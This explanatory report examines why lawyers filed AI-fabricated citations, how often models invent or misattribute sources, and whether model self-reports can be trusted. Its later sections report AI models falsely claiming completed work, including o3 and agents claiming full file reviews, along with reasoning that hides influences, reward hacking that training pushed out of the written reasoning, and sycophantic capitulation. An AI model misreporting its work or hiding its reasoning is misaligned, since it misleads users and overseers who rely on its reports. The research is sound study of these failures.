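| **Thought this tool was different** | A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her citations with an AI-assisted Westlaw product instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. | Yes, about one product |
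| **Relied on a colleague** | A Florida lawyer filed a freelance paralegal's draft without looking up the cases, and said he had not realized that it contained AI-generated text. | No, the wrong belief was about the paralegal's work |
| **Knew and did not check** | A lawyer in Washington, D.C., admitted ignoring a warning from Lexis to double-check the citations. | Not necessarily |

Some lawyers belong in more than one row. The Washington lawyer also thought the Lexis tool was different, having never had a problem with it, and would have "highly recommended it". A South Carolina lawyer blamed both haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology".

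The journalists found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. At least six of those quoted had filed a draft that somebody else wrote. One, in Arizona, said the writer was experienced and the firm had relied on her past performance. Such trust may once have been well founded, but if nobody looks up the citations, it will not change when a colleague starts using a chatbot. In a New York case, the clerk who wrote the draft reported only that she had used Google for research, so she may not have realized that any of it came from AI.

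These accounts are weak evidence of what the lawyers believed. The journalists could only quote people who had offered an explanation, and those people had a reason to claim ignorance. In *Mata*, for example, Castel could impose sanctions on his own initiative only if he found bad faith, and an honest mistake is not bad faith. Blaming an assistant also spares a lawyer from admitting he took the shortcut himself.

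Everyone in the database who filed an invented case in earnest failed to check it, because anyone who looked for the case would have found that it was missing. Pointing this out doesn't explain why they did not look, or why a failed search did not stop them.

### What recent cases add

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse for not verifying a chatbot's output, it no longer is. The court holds lawyers responsible for knowing the risks, though some may still not know them.

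In that case, the judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. Nearly all of the quotations were attributed to real cases, and one was supposedly from the opposing side's brief. Elrod observes that AI errors in court now often take this form. This makes a quick check less useful, since a lawyer who has heard about invented cases and searches for each name will find them all without checking whether the quotations are real.

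The lawyer in *Fletcher* first said that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched several of the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe her. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. However, they had no reason to doubt that she first learned of the errors from the court. She gave her evasive answers after that, so they do not show whether she believed the quotations were real when she filed the brief.

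A second appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, dealt with a professional legal tool in *United States v. Farris* (2026). A staff member uploaded documents from a criminal case to CoCounsel, an AI product on Westlaw, which wrote the first draft of a brief. The court-appointed lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file he submitted was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief cited only real authorities but included three fake quotations. It also claimed that an earlier court had reversed a longer sentence of the kind his client was appealing, when that court had upheld the sentence.

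The lawyer had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined. He said that he was not familiar with CoCounsel and accepted full responsibility. The judges acknowledged his candor but removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They warned that AI remains risky even when it comes from a trusted legal company. (UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17 to 33 percent for such products.)

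Lack of time does not explain this case well, because six hours is more than enough to look up three quotations. The lawyer seems to have spent his effort improving the text instead of checking it. He may have assumed that a tool from Westlaw quotes from Westlaw's cases, though he did not tell the court that.

A New Mexico defense lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction relied on AI for the facts of the case instead of the law. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other trial material, presuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The resulting brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, including a description of the shooter's clothes. In September 2026, the state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt.

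The lawyer said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate. A justice asked whether he watched the news, since lawyers' reliance on AI hallucinations was a front-page story every day. But most of those stories were about invented cases. A person could know that a chatbot makes up cases when asked to find some, and still expect it to stick to a transcript he has given it. That mistake is more understandable than Schwartz's, because the model had the real testimony. It still doesn't excuse the lawyer for not checking the summary when his client was serving a life sentence.

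A suspension in Ohio is harder to attribute to any belief about AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a lawyer who cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. When the federal court told her to produce them or explain why she could not, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases. At a hearing, she offered three more with similar names or from different courts and years. She did not confirm that she had used AI, or admit that she could not find the four cases, until the judge questioned her.

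The state's supreme court suspended her indefinitely on November 24, 2026, for this and for misconduct in other matters. In one of them, her inaction had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment for her former clients. A lawyer who neglects clients in other ways might not have checked the citations, whatever she believed about chatbots.

Repeat offenders are the best evidence that ignorance is only part of the explanation. In April 2026, Alabama's supreme court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again. According to Scientific American, a justice noted that the lawyer then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four cases within 30 days. But some of them may have made all their filings before anyone caught the first.

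### Do time pressure, cost and habit matter more?

A competing explanation is that most lawyers know AI makes mistakes but do not check its citations because they are busy, short of money or used to trusting software. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without enough scrutiny, would produce the same behavior even in lawyers with no definite belief about how the system works.

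Cost helps explain why lawyers turn to chatbots. Schwartz might never have tried ChatGPT if his firm had paid for better access to federal cases. But cost is a weaker explanation for why they don't check the results. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a citation, and the nonprofit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for checking AI output against court records.

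Deadlines explain some cases better than others. In the 404 Media collection, an Indiana lawyer said he'd had three days to file a brief, and a Michigan firm lost its internet connection as midnight approached. But Schwartz had a month's extension to prepare his brief, and he submitted the excerpts in April, about six weeks after the warning from Avianca's lawyers.

Laboratory studies give the rival account some support. In one described by Scientific American, people classified images of people as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile at them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants' first judgments were mostly right, but they usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed. They appeared to take the task seriously, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

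In another study, the advice was right only half the time. Among participants who thought it came from AI, those with a more positive attitude toward AI did worse. The researchers found no such effect when participants thought the advice came from people. This suggests that part of the bias depends on what people believe about AI. Both studies measured whether people deferred to advice, but a lawyer can also look up the case.

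In an experiment at Boston University, researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math, then had them use it for both kinds of task within a time limit. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check them. The warning about math had no significant effect, and few students checked the math. Some said they trusted AI with math anyway, and some said they had too little time.

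Belief and time pressure both mattered in the same experiment. The result may also help explain the New Mexico case. If people can still trust a chatbot with math after an explicit warning, years of news about invented court cases may do little to make a lawyer doubt a chatbot's summary of a transcript.

The two accounts also fit together in theory. The model by Zahedi and colleagues, in which a deadline can lead a lawyer to accept a doubtful answer, leaves out the option of checking it. With that option added, a lawyer who thinks only of her own costs will check a brief if

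chance of an invented case × harm if she files it > cost of checking

Suppose filing an invented case would cost a lawyer $30,000 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody notices, and that checking the brief takes three hours worth $900. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an invented case is above 3 percent. A lawyer who estimates that chance at 1 percent won't check, and one who estimates it at 10 percent will. On the evening of a deadline, the same three hours might be worth $5,000, which raises the threshold to about 17 percent, so the second lawyer won't check either. Better information about the risk would help the first lawyer, but the second needs more time or a faster way to check.

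Incentives can reduce misplaced trust in AI, but they don't seem to be enough. In experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, cash rewards for correct answers and feedback after each task both made people defer less to faulty AI, but one of the researchers said neither eliminated the problem. Court fines give lawyers a similar incentive, but a lawyer who never gets caught receives no feedback.

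Judging by the evidence from the courts, the belief that chatbots look up real cases explains the start of *Mata* well, but the cases of 2026 less well. Lawyers in several recent cases plausibly still held narrower beliefs, such as that a professional tool quotes accurately or that a summary contains only what was in the transcript. Time pressure clearly contributed to some failures, but several of the lawyers had weeks to look up a handful of cases.

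Habit may be the most underrated cause. LoDuca signed a brief without opening the cases it cited because a colleague he had known for decades had written it. Lawyers could do the same long before chatbots existed. It was always careless, but the risk was smaller because a colleague who might misread a case or miss a later ruling would hardly ever invent one. A lawyer who treats a chatbot's draft the same way may have no definite belief about AI, but he is still relying on it to make only the kinds of mistakes a person would.

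## Are cited sources checked, and are answers current?

A lawyer who looks up every case in a chatbot's draft and finds them all has checked more than LoDuca did, but she has tested only part of what people assume when they see a citation. People usually also make the lawyer's four assumptions about web pages, research papers and news reports, and one assumption can be wrong even when another is right. A case can exist although the chatbot never opened it, and a chatbot can accurately summarize a case that a higher court has since overruled. Why the assumptions fail also depends on whether the model writes from what it learned in training or retrieves sources.

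| What the citation implies | How it fails when a model writes from its weights | How it fails with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **The source exists** | The model produces a plausible name and page number that match nothing. | The link is usually real, but the model can add other references from its weights. |
| **Something opened it** | The model opened nothing. | The software may supply only an extract, or stop before it reaches every source. |
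| **It supports the sentence** | The model attributes the wrong content to a real source. | The model misreads the page, or attaches it to a statement that came from elsewhere. |
| **It is still current** | The weights contain nothing from after the knowledge cutoff. | The search returns an old page, or the model doesn't search. |

Users can rarely see whether an AI system opened the sources it cites. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the system added citations after writing its answer, and a reader could not have distinguished them from the citations of a system that had read the pages first.

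### Does the source exist?

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers counted a citation as false if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The figure was 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested.

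The results show that a newer model can be worse in this respect than an older one. All eight models are now out of date, though, and the results don't show how well the paid versions did.

The risk for a whole document is higher than these rates suggest. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have a 49 percent chance of containing at least one false citation, compared with 12 percent for the best GPT-4o version. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. The newer models also cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

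Invented references have spread through research papers too. In a large audit, Yin's team measured the share of cited titles that matched no known work and subtracted the share that had failed to match before ChatGPT existed. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references in biology preprints, 0.27 percent in published biomedical papers, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, an archive of working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. When the team traced biology preprints to the versions that journals published, 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there.

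*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models writing references by themselves, in which between 14 and 95 percent of the references were false. False references are much rarer in papers, presumably because people still choose most references themselves and catch some of the false ones.

Knowing that language models invent references doesn't seem to be enough to keep those references out of papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three major conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. Many researchers in this field study language models, so few of them can have believed that a model looks up every reference it writes. More likely, they or a co-author didn't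 check. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar rise at a conference on computing education, from 3 invented references in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Its method was deliberately strict, so it probably missed some.

Spot checks often miss fabricated references, because these tend to be scattered among real ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 references that were probably fabricated, all of them in four papers. The worst paper had 7 among its 336 references, and a reader who checked ten of them at random would miss all seven about 81 percent of the time. An automatic checker can miss every reference in a paper. The first version of this audit extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four with probable fabrications.

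Finding a source in a search doesn't always prove that it exists, either. When Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his order in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis imported its full text and added links to the citations inside it. According to UNC Law Library, the companies removed the text within a few days. Yin's team found a growing number of invented works listed in Google Scholar because papers had cited them. Such a listing shows only that somebody cited the title, so a reader needs to find the work itself.

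### Does the source support the sentence?

Retrieval makes invented sources less likely, since the software can copy a link from a page it has found. But the model still writes its own description of that page, which can be wrong.

The best-known measurements of this problem in law cover products from 2024. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put over 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which makes Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* reports that the tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent.

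In one test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the decision. A lawyer who looked up the case would have found it in the database and might not have checked who wrote the decision.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The Wilgarten answer was consistent with that claim in a narrow sense, because the citation linked to a real case. The company later said that it had promised accurate linked citations, not perfection. But a customer could easily have taken the slogan to mean that the cases also supported the answers, which is an expectation mismatch even though the guarantee was specific.

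Both companies disputed the study, and Thomson Reuters said its own tests found a lower rate. LLRX quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the companies relied on internal data they hadn't published. The researchers finished testing in April 2024, before either company released its current AI assistant, so the figures are not a fair estimate of how today's products perform.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports how journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, which included outdated information.

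These figures imply that between 11 and 25 percent of the answers had a serious sourcing problem but no serious accuracy problem. Checking only whether such an answer is true won't reveal the problem, but a reader who opens the link to learn more, or cites it in her own work, will find that it doesn't say what the assistant claimed.

### Can another AI system check the citations?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers were unlikely to have used AI, and planted errors in half of them. There were five kinds of error: a case that doesn't exist, a name that doesn't match the reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a false account of what the court decided. They also took from an earlier study 300 AI-written statements about court decisions and added them to the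 test.

The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows results for two of the agents per 100 errors, calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, in the researchers' own software** | 84 | about 122 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8, in Anthropic's Claude Code** | 63 | about 20 |

GPT-5 would point out more errors to a lawyer, but most of its warnings would be wrong. She could take each of Claude Code's warnings more seriously, but a report with no warnings would be weaker evidence that the brief had no errors. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

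Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two thirds. Schwartz made the opposite mistake in *Mata*, when he took a failed search as a sign that his database was incomplete. A failed search can mean either that the citation is false or that the database is incomplete, so the agent or lawyer has to look elsewhere before deciding.

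GPT-5 compared text well when it could get the text. It found 95 percent of the altered quotations and 83 percent of the false accounts of decisions, but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers. Free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers, so a better model would not necessarily solve this problem.

The agent also left some sources unchecked. The researchers allowed 30 actions per excerpt, and GPT-5 reached that limit in 29.5 percent of them. Reaching the limit accounted for over a third of the missed errors they examined. The excerpts had a median of only two case citations, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000. Someone told that an agent has checked the citations would therefore need to know which ones it reached.

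People make citation errors too. GPT-5 found more than ten in the original briefs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give the example of a lawyer who typed volume 216 instead of 276. A wrong reference therefore doesn't prove that a lawyer used AI, though correcting a typing error like this one still leads to a real case.

### Why do answers go out of date?

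A citation can pass every check so far and still give the reader an outdated answer. On October 28, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), about its ranking of AI models. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Suppose someone asks a chatbot in December which model leads the ranking, and its search returns the October page. The chatbot could answer "Gemini 4 Carbon" and link to that page, and the answer would be wrong even though the page is real, the chatbot opened it, and it supports the answer.

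A model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 that answered without searching would get this wrong for a different reason, since its training data would contain neither page. The user could correct the first mistake by checking the source's date, but an answer given without searching might have no source to check.

Access to search doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that models that misjudge their own knowledge may not use a tool when they need it. Facts that change are especially hard for a model to judge. An officeholder's name may appear thousands of times in the training data, and nothing in the weights can show that someone else took over after the cutoff, so the model may give the old name with no sign of uncertainty.

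In the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis when at least one broadcaster asked who the pope was, although Francis had already died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

A legal source can remain genuine and relevant after it stops being valid. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. The tool had retrieved the most important document, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. Looking up *Arturo D.* would only have confirmed that the case existed and contained the rule.

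Free databases are little help in checking whether a case is still good law. CourtListener does not have this information, according to Liu and colleagues, so neither an agent that relies on it nor a person without a paid subscription can easily check. A chatbot may truthfully say it has verified a case against a free database without having confirmed that the case is still good law, which matters most to the court.

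### How often do models guess?

A model that cannot find an answer could say so, and a user might reasonably expect it to. Whether this expectation is accurate depends heavily on the model. Artificial Analysis measures it with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson and colleagues describe the original version. The models could not use tools, and their instructions were to answer only if they were confident. The company calls its measure the hallucination rate:

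hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

The rate is how often a model guessed when it couldn't fully answer a question, not the share of its answers that are false. In late 2026, it ranged from 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

The difference matters because models also vary in how many questions they answer correctly. The table gives approximate shares of all questions for three models. Artificial Analysis states the share of correct answers for Carbon and implies it for Argon. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its hallucination rate and its overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

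| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort** | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 4 percent of Argon's were wrong, compared with 7 percent of Carbon's and 21 percent of Opus 5.5's. Artificial Analysis reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. This puts Astra above Opus 5.5, so Astra can have answered no more than about a fifth of all questions incorrectly, despite its rate of 59 percent.

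Someone who switched from Argon to Opus 5.5 would get about a third more right answers and eight times as many wrong ones. Per 100 questions, they would get about 17 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. The switch is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good.

These rates are too high to use as estimates for everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert would be expected to answer. The current version, with 3,000 private questions, still allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and a chatbot with search would find many of the answers. The test also isn't designed to catch outdated knowledge, since fewer than 2 percent of the original questions were about facts first available in 2025.

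Still, because the models differ, people can't form one accurate expectation of how "AI" behaves when it lacks an answer. A user of Argon would learn that the chatbot usually admits when it doesn't know. If she assumed other AI systems did the same, she would trust Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra too much. Even staying with the same company wouldn't protect her, because Carbon's rate was almost three times Argon's.

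### How often do people open the sources?

The most direct evidence comes from web search. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a link in the AI summary in 1 percent of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

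It can be reasonable not to open a source. Many searches are about trivial matters, and a person may already know enough to recognize the right answer. People who ask a chatbot for legal research may also behave differently from people who glance at a search summary. But if most users don't open the sources, few will discover when a source doesn't support the answer.

Surveys measure checking in general, which could mean opening a source, searching again or asking a colleague. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite one survey in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. These figures are self-reported, so some respondents may have exaggerated how careful they are. Others may use AI mostly for tasks such as rewording an email,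 where there is little to verify.

Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 82 percent had heard of hallucinations and 68 percent said they had encountered one. Several said they adjusted their trust to the importance of the question, which is sensible if they then check the important answers. But over half of those who had noticed a hallucination said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. That would help them spot an answer that contradicts itself, but not a well-written one that links to a real court case and names the wrong judge.

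## Can users rely on what a model says about itself?

A user who doesn't want to open an answer's sources can ask the chatbot whether it checked them. She is then relying on another expectation, that a model can report truthfully on itself. If it could, she could easily correct many of her other expectations by asking whether it had searched, run the program or read the whole file.

| The model's statement | What the user takes it to rest on | Why it can be false |
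|---|---|---|
| **"I checked this"** | A record of what the system did | The model writes the statement as text, and nothing makes the text match the record. |
| **"Here is my reasoning"** | The process that produced the answer | The explanation can leave out something that influenced the answer. |
| **"I can do this for you"** | Knowledge of the product's tools and of the model's own success rate | The model may have no information about the tools, and it tends to overestimate its success. |
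| **"Yes, I'm sure"** | A second check | The model may only be answering again from the same information. |

A colleague who says "I looked it up" normally remembers doing so. If a model used a search tool, its input usually contains a record of the search, which makes the model more likely to report the search accurately but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### "I checked this"

In April 2025, the research group Transluce examined an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* quotes Transluce's finding that o3 often claimed to have taken actions for the user that it had not taken, and defended these claims at length when questioned. A user who asked follow-up questions could therefore end up more convinced of something false.

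Newer models also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service's code for security problems. All the files fit within each model's input limit. The researchers asked the models how they had scoped the review, then compared their answers with the logs of their tool calls. They counted a file as opened if the model had received even one line that appeared nowhere else.

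Agents left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in those runs.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
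| **Grok 4.6** | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| **All 12 models** | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

A user who sees only the report can't tell a true claim from a false one. Even if every agent that opened all the files had claimed a complete review, only 47 percent of such claims would have been true.

The false claims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77 percent), but they had warned the user.

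These rates would be too pessimistic for ordinary tasks. The test had only five scenarios, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 percent of the episodes of misaligned behavior (not 23 percent of all sessions).

OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. If a grader can't see what an agent did, a report that admits a gap may score worse than one that claims to be complete. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, and 94 percent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. But the test did not include o3, so the change may have helped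 without solving the problem.

An agent can also make false claims by building on an earlier report. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of agents that emailed charities about a tool they had made. One charity, Heifer, turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and the claim grew over dozens of emails. In one, Sonnet told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but o3 had done that test. An agent that accurately repeated what another agent had written would still have misinformed the reader.

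### "Here is my reasoning"

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "native explainability" for the belief that a model can faithfully explain what it wrote earlier in a conversation. One of them watched a developer ask a chatbot why it had suggested certain code. The developer was confident that the reply would describe the model's actual reasoning. Some programmers use such explanations as their only check on the code. An explanation can help a programmer who compares it with the code line by line, but the model writes it after the code, and it can contain good reasons that had nothing to do with how the model produced the code.

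Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In an early experiment, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The measured rate also depends on the method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

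A user who reads only the final answer learns less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Reasoning only** | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning and answer** | 32.4% |
| **Answer only** | 0.5% |
| **Neither** | 11.8% |

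DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the best record in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5 percent of its cases. Its answers were among the least informative, although its reasoning was among the most informative.

Searching for keywords is a crude method because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain them. The models were also not asked to list what had influenced them, so leaving out the hint was not a false answer. The omission still misleads a reader who assumes the stated reasons are complete. For example, a lawyer who mentions the outcome her client wants could get an analysis that leans toward that outcome but gives only legal reasons.

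Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example of reward hacking, or taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that this was an accident. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end, according to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

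Both percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's answers. Signs of shortcuts became 26 percent more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The penalty apparently made the model mention shortcuts less without making it take fewer. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

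Changes in how models work could weaken this evidence further. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, The Information reported that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth, which can make written reasoning a less faithful record, though this had not been a problem in practice with its Astra model.

### "I can do this for you"

One of O'Brien's co-authors recalls a chatbot that told a user a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later and asked for a progress update.

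When developers describe a product's tools in the model's input, the model has a basis for saying accurately what it can do. Otherwise it has only its training text, which may describe other products or older versions of the same one. For the same reason, a chatbot can be wrong about which model it is, a mistake users may think unlikely.

A model that has the right tools can still misjudge how well it will use them. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of them were overconfident, though most predicted better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, but often poor because those estimates were too high. A user who hands over a job because the model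 expects to succeed is relying on the same overconfident estimate.

Models don't necessarily estimate their success more accurately after finishing a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents estimated a solution's chance of being correct less accurately after seeing it than agents did before starting. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an older study in which people and chatbots tried to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterward estimated that it had got more than 14 right. People were overconfident too, but they typically lowered their estimates after doing a task.

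### "Are you sure?"

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented cases was real, it said yes. People who ask such a question probably expect the chatbot to check again. Without tools, though, it just receives its earlier answer and the user's doubt as input and writes another reply.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested this on 200 math and reasoning questions. After each answer, they challenged the model in one of two ways, starting from the same first answer each time. The table shows how many answers were right.

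| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2's score fell by half after a polite question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the question but backed down when flatly contradicted. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that training on people's ratings encourages this behavior, because raters may prefer an apology and a new answer to a defense of the original one.

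A changed answer therefore means different things for different models. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6, while Gemini 3 Pro changed 2 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 7. Doubting a model's answer is also unlikely to help it find one it doesn't know. Gemini 3 Pro still gave wrong answers to 24 of the 31 questions it had first missed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models dropped right answers about 42 percent of the time under pushback, but reached the right answer only 13 or 14 percent of the time when they had been wrong.

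*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 mostly newer models by replaying the same conversations with and without a line of pushback. On moral questions, a model's reaction to an opposing opinion barely predicted its reaction to simple doubt. GPT-5 mini gave up its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Neither kind of pushback made Claude Opus 5 give up its verdict more often. Models gave way most on questions where their answers had already varied between attempts. The lawyer may be especially affected, since *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models abandoned right answers more easily on professional law than on mathematics.

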